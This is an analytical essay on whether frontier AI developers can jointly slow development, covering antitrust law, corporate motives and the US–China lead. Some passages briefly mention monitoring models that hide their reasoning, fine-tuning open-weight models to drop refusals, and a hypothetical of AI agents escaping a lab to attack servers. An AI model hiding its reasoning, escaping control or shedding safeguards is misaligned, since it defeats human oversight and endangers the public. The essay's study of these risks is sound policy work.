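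OpenAI's positions look more like a response to politics in Washington. Altman asked senators for licensing in 2023, told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", and was calling for limits again in 2026. Political attitudes in Washington had changed each time, though his view of the risk may have changed too.

Fear of legislation is a good explanation for the Accord, which required little of its signers and might help prevent stricter rules, but it is a weaker explanation for the delays. Google, Meta and xAI face the same voters and the same Congress as Anthropic and OpenAI, so public pressure can't easily explain why only Anthropic and OpenAI have given something up. The pressure may have affected those two more because their own models had caused incidents.

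### Share offerings and investors

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX, xAI's parent, set in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The day its shares began trading, Amodei promised that neither business nor political pressure would set the pace of the company's work (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026)).

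Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he argues that it comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions, because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Altman had put off OpenAI's own offering, which makes Amodei look worse by comparison.

Whether the offering contradicts Amodei's beliefs depends on which beliefs you mean. Someone who thinks a careful company has to stay at the frontier to influence the others will want $81 billion to stay there, and can sincerely fear catastrophe while still speeding up the race.

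Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after the sale, which may suggest that it did not talk about safety mainly to please investors. But it may also have waited until it had the money. Anthropic had earlier lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That refusal shows some willingness to lose money on principle, although the principle had little to do with capability thresholds.

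Anthropic has been a public company for less than three weeks. Its shareholders will now have their own views about delays, but it is too early to tell how much those views will matter.

### Is slowing down a way to stay ahead?

The most hostile explanation is that leading developers want to pause the race while they are ahead, or to impose costs on smaller rivals. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei wrote his first essay. He thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. Under these proposals, governments would make everyone else adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has.

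Karpf's argument is partly persuasive. Amodei asked for a slowdown only after Anthropic had moved ahead, and the timing suits him, whatever his reasons for not wanting one in 2023. Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had compared AI models to aircraft and called for mandatory tests and for the government to have the power to block a release.

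The motive also doesn't explain the unilateral delays well. A leader that wants to freeze the race needs its rivals to stop, but Anthropic's six weeks and OpenAI's pauses gave rivals time to catch up. The accusation also doesn't depend much on who is ahead. In online comments collected by InfoQ, one person accuses Anthropic of using the panic to secure a protected position and OpenAI of wanting a freeze before it runs out of cash. If both strong and weak companies have a selfish reason to slow down, we can't use selfishness to predict which ones will.

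In September, David Sacks had dared the companies to slow down without a law. After Amodei's second essay, he made a more specific charge against a model bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to InfoQ, the bill covers any model that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Sacks put today's frontier at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, and noted that the Californian and New York laws start at 10²⁶. The bill also counts all the computing power behind a model, including later training, so a start-up that adapts someone else's large open-weight model might face the full set of duties (risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators) and the possibility that a court suspends its product.

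Such costs are much the same for large and small companies. If they came to $5 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025 percent of it on them, and a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Amodei says he wants rules that apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies, and the bill as Sacks describes it would not meet that aim.

Sacks's complaint is more convincing than his proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan wrote on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Most of those models would escape the law under the higher threshold, so a company drafting rules to spare itself would have chosen it. Exempting modest changes to a model that someone else trained would protect the start-up better.

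### Anthropic's leaked bill

Politico published a confidential bill in October that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, apparently the same one that Sacks attacked. It offers an unusual test of the company's aims, because Anthropic hadn't written it for the public. The Next Web described its main terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They are weaker than what Amodei asked for in his essays before and after:

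| | Amodei's essay, June | Leaked bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private testers that it authorises and inspects | Evaluators who need no licence | A government agency, or licensed testers |
| When the government can block a model | When outside assessment points to an unacceptable risk | When it can show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | When the risk to the public is unacceptable |
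| Stricter state laws | – | Overrides some of them | Allowed in most areas |

The second row matters most for a shared threshold. Suppose testers find that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, but nobody has tried to use it that way. The government could probably call this an unacceptable risk. It would have much more trouble persuading a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, so the release might go ahead.

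Innocent explanations are possible. Anthropic may have thought a modest bill had a better chance in a divided Congress. Amodei had said in June that the power to block models needed protection against political favouritism, and a court would provide some of that protection. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Still, Anthropic was asking for less in private than its chief executive, Amodei, asked for in public. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. The stronger terms returned in November, after the leak, and it is unclear whether Amodei had wanted them all along or was repairing the damage. Some critics say Anthropic wants to stifle its rivals, and others say it wants a weak law. They can't both be entirely right, but both could object to a bill that covers many small companies and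 rarely stops a large one.

### How much is left for belief to explain?

Whether developers expect harm soon explains very little about who signs a common text. Huang and Mensch signed even though they opposed a slowdown or dismissed the danger, and the terms gave them no reason to refuse.

Expecting harm soon probably explains part of who makes sacrifices. No developer in the first table has accepted a costly delay while its leaders dismissed the danger. Law, public opinion and investors also matter, but they apply to all the large American developers, so they don't easily explain why two of them differ from the rest. The wish to protect a lead applies only to the companies in front, but it predicts their demands on rivals better than it predicts delays to their own work. Pressure from worried staff is the most promising alternative explanation, but it stems mostly from the staff's own belief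 in the danger.

Fear is not enough, though. Musk has been afraid for more than a decade, and Anthropic's leaders were afraid in February when they loosened their policy. The two companies that slowed down had also seen dangerous behaviour in their own models, had employees who could complain loudly, and were far enough ahead to delay by a few weeks. Google shares some of these conditions and has a worried scientist in Hassabis, but the people who control the company rarely talk about catastrophe.

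The sacrifices so far are also small, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing them to a strong expectation of harm. With the invented payoffs of the earlier example, a leader who expects a 25 percent chance of severe harm soon should join a limit that requires sacrifices if rivals are at least 43 percent likely to comply, so someone with that belief should be willing to give up a good deal. Anthropic's short delays so far go beyond what a company would do purely for show, but fairly mild worry, or strong worry combined with distrust of rivals, would be enough to produce them.

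## Does competition law allow developers to coordinate?

Even two developers that fear a catastrophe and trust each other may have a reason not to agree on a limit, because the agreement could be illegal in the United States. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, lets a company slow down on its own but stops competitors from jointly making some decisions that each should make alone.

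The main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement without looking at the effects: fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up customers and restricting output. If three steelmakers agree to produce 10 percent less steel, they can't defend the agreement by proving that prices stayed fair.

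Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the outcome depends heavily on whether a court applies the rule of reason.

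An agreement to slow down AI would restrict how fast products improve rather than how many subscriptions a company sells, which is unusual but still counts as a harm. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, lists suppressing innovation alongside restricting output and coordinating prices as signs of a harmful collaboration. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The case settled, so no court decided whether such an agreement was illegal. AI developers would be holding back a technology that may endanger the public rather than one that protects it, but their promise not to get ahead of one another would be much the same.

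### Why safety is a weak defence

The obvious defence is that the agreement prevents a disaster. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and that people would get hurt in the buildings they designed. The Court refused to weigh this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The defendants could argue that their rule helped competition, but not that competition itself was dangerous.

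The argument that AI companies will cut corners on safety if they race is almost the same. One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the 1978 judgment arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. The expert also worries that if safety could justify such a loss, other social goals would soon follow.

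Safety can be relevant because it can be part of what customers buy. A standard that stops chatbots from leaking users' files makes the product better for customers, and a court could take that into account. But a filter that stops a stranger from designing a pathogen mostly protects people who are not the developer's customers in that transaction. When a safeguard prevents a worse catastrophe, more of its benefit falls outside the market the court is examining.

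### Which kinds of cooperation are riskiest?

No court has ruled on any of these arrangements between AI developers, so the ranking below is a judgment based on the general rules.

| Cooperation | Example | Risk in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | A method for catching models that hide their reasoning | Low | Everyone learns something and nobody promises to do less |
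| Sharing test results | A warning about a new jailbreak | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Results can reveal a rival's plans |
| Common technical standard | One agreed test for help with biological weapons | Low to moderate | Members may design it to shut others out |
| Common limit on capability | No model past an agreed score until monitoring improves | High | It stops rivals from improving their products |
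| Joint delay | Every developer starts its next training run in January | Highest | It looks most like an agreement to restrict output |

Even low-risk forms of coordination make the companies nervous. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to help each other detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone copies a model by collecting its answers. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other, although this defence against outsiders placed no limits on their own models.

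Test results need more care because they can reveal business plans. Suppose OpenAI privately tells Anthropic that a model due in March is much better at programming than anything on sale. Anthropic might then decide that it can't catch up and delay its own launch, even though neither company mentioned a delay. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) told US regulators that sharing forward-looking plans for output and innovation should remain "highly suspect". ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) propose safe harbours for sharing less sensitive data, such as data that is old, anonymous or combined across companies. An outside evaluator could also hold the scores and tell the other developers only whether a model exceeds an agreed threshold.

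Competition law also favours thresholds that each developer can pass by its own efforts. Suppose developers agree that a model able to coach a novice through making a pathogen must have a filter that blocks 99 percent of test attacks. This resembles a product standard. A company that builds the filter in a month can launch in a month, so the companies still compete, on safeguards as well as ability. If they agree instead that nobody goes further until the whole field has found a better way to monitor models, the agreement resembles a joint halt, because a company gains nothing by being careful sooner than the rest. However, thresholds that developers can pass on their own probably do less to slow the race.

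### The European rule

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also bans agreements that restrict competition, and it names limits on "technical development" as an example. It applies to American companies when their agreements affect the European market. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million under this article. They had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do it. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the agreement.

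Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 contains an exemption in its own text. An agreement qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- it restricts competition no more than it needs to;
- it doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Developers could argue that safer AI is technical progress. They could also cite the Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, under which a sustainability agreement's wider benefits to society can count if the beneficiaries largely overlap with the customers. Nearly every customer would benefit from avoiding a global catastrophe. Developers would find it harder to show that a pause was no longer than necessary, because nobody can say how much time safety research needs.

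OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with" a careful rival close to AGI is a difficult case under the last condition, because if OpenAI kept it, one of a handful of leading developers would leave the race by arrangement with another. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield discussed the promise in their 2021 article on AI cooperation and antitrust.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* are seeking a jury trial, triple damages and an injunction. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, and argue that a subscription is worth less if the rivals have agreed to improve their products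 more slowly.

The plaintiffs object to companies using a private agreement in place of a law, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The complaint relies on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. It alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." By its account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other leaders' replies were the acceptance, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI confirmed the agreement by describing the three companies' safety collaboration. The complaint also cites the July statement by AI company employees. Stan notes that the plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If that argument succeeds,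 other developers will be more reluctant to ask in public whether a plan is legal.

To win, the plaintiffs must first prove that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that alleging similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough for a case to go ahead, because each may have reached the same decision alone. But an agreement needn't be secret or signed. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The Court inferred an agreement from the way the distributors went along with the request.

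An open essay calling on rivals to slow down together has something in common with that letter, but the replies were much vaguer than the distributors' conduct, and none promised a slowdown. The case against xAI looks weakest because Lehane didn't name it as part of the collaboration.

The plaintiffs must then show that the agreement restrained competition. They want the court to treat it as an output restriction and condemn it outright, but judges are usually reluctant to do that with an unfamiliar arrangement. Finally, they must show that the slowdown hurt them, which is difficult in a suit filed within a week of the alleged deal. The delays that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced since then might help the plaintiffs, but each company can say that it acted alone and for its own reasons, and OpenAI's first pause came before the essay.

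The damages could still be large. If a slowdown made each subscription worth $1 less a month for a year, and the class had 10 million members, the damages would be $120 million. The law would triple that to $360 million, and each defendant could be liable for all of it. The press has reported no ruling so far, and the first real test will probably be whether a judge dismisses the complaint.

### Do developers need a waiver?

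In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting safety work.

Altman and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which developers can do mostly through the low-risk kinds of cooperation. Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of progress, which are among the riskiest kinds. A waiver for conversations might not protect a limit agreed in them. Developers would need a broader exemption for that, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for one that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

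Developers seeking an antitrust exemption have found little sympathy. The administration calls their request "moat-digging", meaning that they want protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the sincerity of companies that seek safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some more receptive senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but Congress had enacted none when the subscribers sued.

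In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published anonymous answers from its panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought an exemption written by Congress would soon be out of date, while regulators could amend or withdraw guidance more easily. The Chamber didn't say how many experts replied, so their reasons are more useful than the fact that most opposed an exemption.

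The experts prefer a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. There is currently no general guidance, because the department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were working on an update. But neither guidelines nor a letter can stop a customer from suing. *Buist* is a private case, and it could have gone ahead even if the Justice Department had approved everything the companies said.

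### How developers can lower the risk

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The legally safest course is for each developer to adopt its own threshold, for its own reasons, and publish it. Rivals may read it and independently choose the same one, so OpenAI's "common limits" could spread without a contract. Competition law is not a valid reason for a company to refuse to hold back a dangerous model on its own.

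Conditional commitments are legally riskier, because "we will stop if you stop" sounds like an offer. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal that a price war could end if the company's rival cooperated. The FTC treated the invitation itself as unlawful, and Valassis settled. A developer that promises to match the safeguards it sees at other companies takes less legal risk than one that names a rival and proposes terms, although that rival is the company that most needs to hear them.

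A standards body, such as the one Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning, can also reduce the risk if it listens to outsiders and bases its rules on evidence. The Supreme Court showed the danger in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), where makers of steel electrical conduit, who had raised safety concerns about plastic conduit, packed a fire-safety association's meeting to vote it down. A 2004 law limits damages against standards organisations that notify the government, but not against their members. A small developer that failed the new body's tests could therefore still sue the three founders.

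Official approval does not necessarily protect companies from antitrust claims. In 1940, oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to prop up prices, and the Court held that this gave them no immunity. Trump's signature on the White House Accord would probably not protect a capability limit that the six companies agreed on at their regular meetings. The companies would be safer if a government agency chose the limit and required each of them to meet it. Congress can also authorise coordination in advance. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency let medical suppliers work together during the pandemic under the Defense Production Act, which gave them a defence against antitrust claims.

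A new statute would offer the firmest protection. Lawfare suggests modelling one on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks, though such a statute would cover warnings and research better than a pause. If a law set the thresholds itself, as under Amodei's fifth principle, companies would need no exemption to comply, because they would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with each other. Competitors may also lobby for such a law together, because US courts protect joint appeals to government. Anthropic and OpenAI could draft a common threshold for Congress with little legal risk, but the risk would be much greater if they agreed to follow it before Congress had voted.

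## Can an agreement work if Chinese and open-weight developers stay outside it?

Even a limit in US law would bind only the developers within its reach. Moonshot in Beijing could carry on, and so could anyone who has already downloaded a model's weights. If the members of an agreement led everyone else by six months and stopped training altogether, the best outsider would catch up in six months, and any ability the members were holding back would soon exist anyway. Pausing for longer would then delay only the members' own products.

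Slowing down spreads the same delay over a longer period. Let L be the lead, in months of normal progress, and let the members work at a fraction s of normal speed while outsiders carry on as before. Then

months until outsiders catch up = L ÷ (1 − s)

If developers with a six-month lead slow to half speed while the others continue at full speed, the others catch up in twelve months. If the leaders slow only to 80 percent of normal speed, catching up takes thirty months. In both cases the frontier ends up six months behind where it would have been, so a limit that only some developers keep can delay the frontier by at most the length of their lead.

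Amodei accepts this constraint. He wrote, in a passage Berkowitz quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down more, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

### How many months is the lead?

The main estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, the US agency NIST in its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, and Britain's AI Security Institute, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

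| Source | What it compares | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models with the US frontier, on many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| NIST, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier, on many benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Open-weight with closed models, on cyberattack | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | The same | 4 to 7 months |
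| AISI, December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, on simulated networks | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's release to Kimi's open weights |

Six months is a fair middle value for the lead, which varies a lot between skills. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, government testers at NIST found it far behind at hacking, with a score of 32.2 percent against an average of 76.2 percent for top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That estimate is rough because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

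In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei never says which lead he means. This matters for shared thresholds because a limit on help with biological weapons depends on the lead in biology, which none of the estimates in the table measures separately.

The estimates also measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level (the backward gap), but an agreement depends on how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier (the forward gap). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes the two and notes that the forward gap is harder to estimate. Suppose the best outsider is now where the leaders were six months ago, the leaders have since gained 12 points on some index, and the outsider gains 12 points a year. The backward gap is then six months, but the forward gap is a year. If US progress did speed up in 2026, the usable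 lead may be longer than the table suggests, although copying a method that is known to work is easier than inventing it, which would shorten the lead.

Anthropic and OpenAI also reportedly have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and comparisons of public models don't include that part of their lead.

### How much delay would a six-month lead pay for?

A six-month lead would not cover the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain for safety research, and his proposed waiting period would use up most of it. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If outsiders didn't slow down at all, that would leave a lead of one to two and a half months. Anthropic's current 14-day wait would delay such AI by about four weeks.

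Lifland concludes that a domestic slowdown isn't enough. The project believes that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long". It proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, US developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and he seems more hopeful about what the United States can achieve alone.

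Ordinary safeguards use up much less of the lead than a halt would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the US advantage in computing power at about tenfold, equivalent to a year or two, and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. A developer that slowed by 2 percent would lose about a week a year. That estimate now looks optimistic for the strongest models, because OpenAI's monitoring of Astra alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Even so, a company slowed by 20 percent would take thirty months to use up a six-month lead.

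Outsiders may also slow down when the leaders do. Some of their progress comes from studying US models or from distilling them. *America First* argues that pacing among US companies would therefore probably slow open models elsewhere too, but calls this speculation. If outsiders work at a fraction r of normal speed, then

total delay = L × (1 − s) ÷ (r − s)

If members have a six-month lead and slow to half speed while outsiders run at 80 percent of full speed, the outsiders need twenty months to catch up, and the frontier is ten months late instead of six. If outsiders also fall to half speed, they never catch up. Holding back public releases may slow outsiders more than pausing training would, because they can't distil a model they can't query.

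### What Chinese developers have accepted

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, all Chinese developers, have accepted the principle of stopping at a threshold by joining the Seoul commitments. But Zhipu still has not published a framework that sets one.

More Chinese companies have signed a domestic text. In December 2024, seventeen firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, made safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a body with close government ties. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and support safety research. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that these promises resembled those of Western companies. But the Chinese commitments don't specify any ability at which a company would stop, so they are closer to the White House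 commitments of 2023 than to the Seoul text.

The clearest Chinese threshold for halting a model comes from a laboratory that is not among the country's strongest developers. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "yellow lines" (early warnings) and "red lines" (intolerable risk) for hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

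The laboratory also tested recent models from several companies. None crossed a red line, but the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Models have improved a lot since then, so the results are weak evidence about today's models. But they show that Chinese researchers can run the kind of test a shared threshold would need.

Safety thresholds from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot would matter most, but none of these companies is known to have published any. METR's comparison of twelve safety policies in late 2025 included no Chinese developer.

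Some people inside these companies are still worried. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his specialist work within a year. Liu thinks that if he slacked off, other companies would build the same models anyway, which leaves him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". People in an assurance game reason this way when they expect nobody else to stop. But Liu also wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to provide it. He might welcome a joint slowdown but reject one that left Anthropic ahead.

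### What the two governments have signalled

In China the government's attitude probably matters more than company promises, since it could impose a threshold on every developer there at once.

China's first response to Amodei was hostile. His September essay proposed eventual coordination with China, but it also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the US seeks "technological hegemony in AI". The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). One Chinese researcher pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. These criticisms are partly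 propaganda, but Amodei does want cooperation and containment at the same time, as he says himself.

Berkowitz wrote that weekend that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt, but that was less clearly true two months later. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

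The two presidents have also discussed AI twice. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Amodei applauded the reporting channel. When the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China said AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

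A hotline could be useful sooner than a treaty. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American servers, Washington could quickly learn that it was an accident. So far, the two sides have agreed to talk and may have agreed that neither should allow one particular use of AI, but they have not announced any model capability to limit, test to run or obligation to hold anything back.

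### The chip rule could lengthen the lead and sour the talks

The US has meanwhile tightened its restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies have needed licences since 19 November 2026 for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips abroad. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips abroad.

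If that halved the outsiders' rate of progress, a six-month lead would grow to twelve months within a year with US developers at full speed. If US developers also slowed to half speed, the lead would not shrink. Amodei has long made this case. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he favoured export controls over acceleration as a way to stay ahead of the adversary, because acceleration leaves less time to be careful. In a paper published in May, Anthropic argued that the democracies' lead depends on computing power and that they should avoid helping China to catch up.

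But longer gaps between releases don't necessarily mean proportionally slower progress, and Chinese companies have adapted to chip controls before. The rule may also badly damage trust. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming US lead could make China think its chance to act is running out, and cites a 2025 report in which analysts feared that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. In the participation model, the rule makes China less likely to comply with a joint limit, though it also lets the US hold a limit alone for longer.

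Chip export licences could partly restrict Chinese developers' computing power while also encouraging them to join an agreement, if the licences depended on how the developers behaved. For example, the US could offer some computing power to Chinese developers that adopt a shared biological threshold and let inspectors test their models. If developers can't get chips whatever they promise, chip controls give them no reason to accept the threshold.

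The China argument also warrants some care because of its role in US politics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used it against safety rules in newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings. A short lead does limit how long a company can stop, but it is a poor reason to skip a safeguard that would delay a release by a week.

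### Why a developer can't add safeguards after publishing the weights

Most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, or soon become so. NDTV reports that Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launch, and that Alibaba said it would do the same with Qwen3.8 Max. Chinese firms release weights as much for commercial reasons as on principle. DW reports that those facing US chip curbs have prioritised open models built on "good enough" technology.

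The four layers of protection in Anthropic's plan against misuse all require control over the computers that run the model. With an open-weight model, the user runs a copy, so the developer can't vet customers, see their questions or close an account. The user can also leave out the classifier that scans answers, because it is a separate program. If somebody finds a new jailbreak, the developer can fix the next version but not the copies people already have. Users can even stop the model itself from refusing by training it a little further on examples of compliance. AISI notes that nobody can recall a model after its release. According to The Decoder, AISI has also warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models that are good at hacking.

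An open-weight developer can "apply the safeguards before deployment" only by changing what the model knows or keeping the weights private. Changing what the model knows is partly possible. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models then resisted attempts to teach it back to them over 10,000 steps of further training, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A well-resourced group might therefore get round the filter, but a novice would find it much harder.

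An open release should be judged by what the model can do after someone has removed its protections. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous in biology and hacking as it could make it, and judged that even this copy stayed below the company's "High" threshold. Any open-weight developer could adopt the same threshold.

Meta has become less committed to openness. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta's policy sets a point at which it would stop, but its baseline moves with what others release, so Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi or Qwen could loosen Meta's limit.

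Mistral releases many of its models openly and signed both the Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the EU Code. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk, so Mistral can't avoid the Code's main requirements for its largest models by releasing them openly. Its chief executive has expressed doubts about extreme risks, so it would probably set a high threshold. Mistral is further from the frontier than the leading Chinese developers, so its absence from a new agreement would matter less than theirs.

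### Why broad agreements tend to ask for little

Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in a treaty that no higher authority could enforce. An agreement is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that a stable agreement can have many members only when full cooperation would benefit countries little more than no cooperation.

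A simple case shows why. Ten identical countries can each cut pollution. Every unit cut is worth 1 to each country, wherever it happens, and a country that cuts q units pays q²/2. Acting alone, each cuts one unit. If k countries sign a treaty and maximise their joint benefit, each member cuts k units, because it now counts what its cuts are worth to all k of them. The payoffs are

member: k²/2 + 10 − k

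outsider: k² + 10 − k − ½

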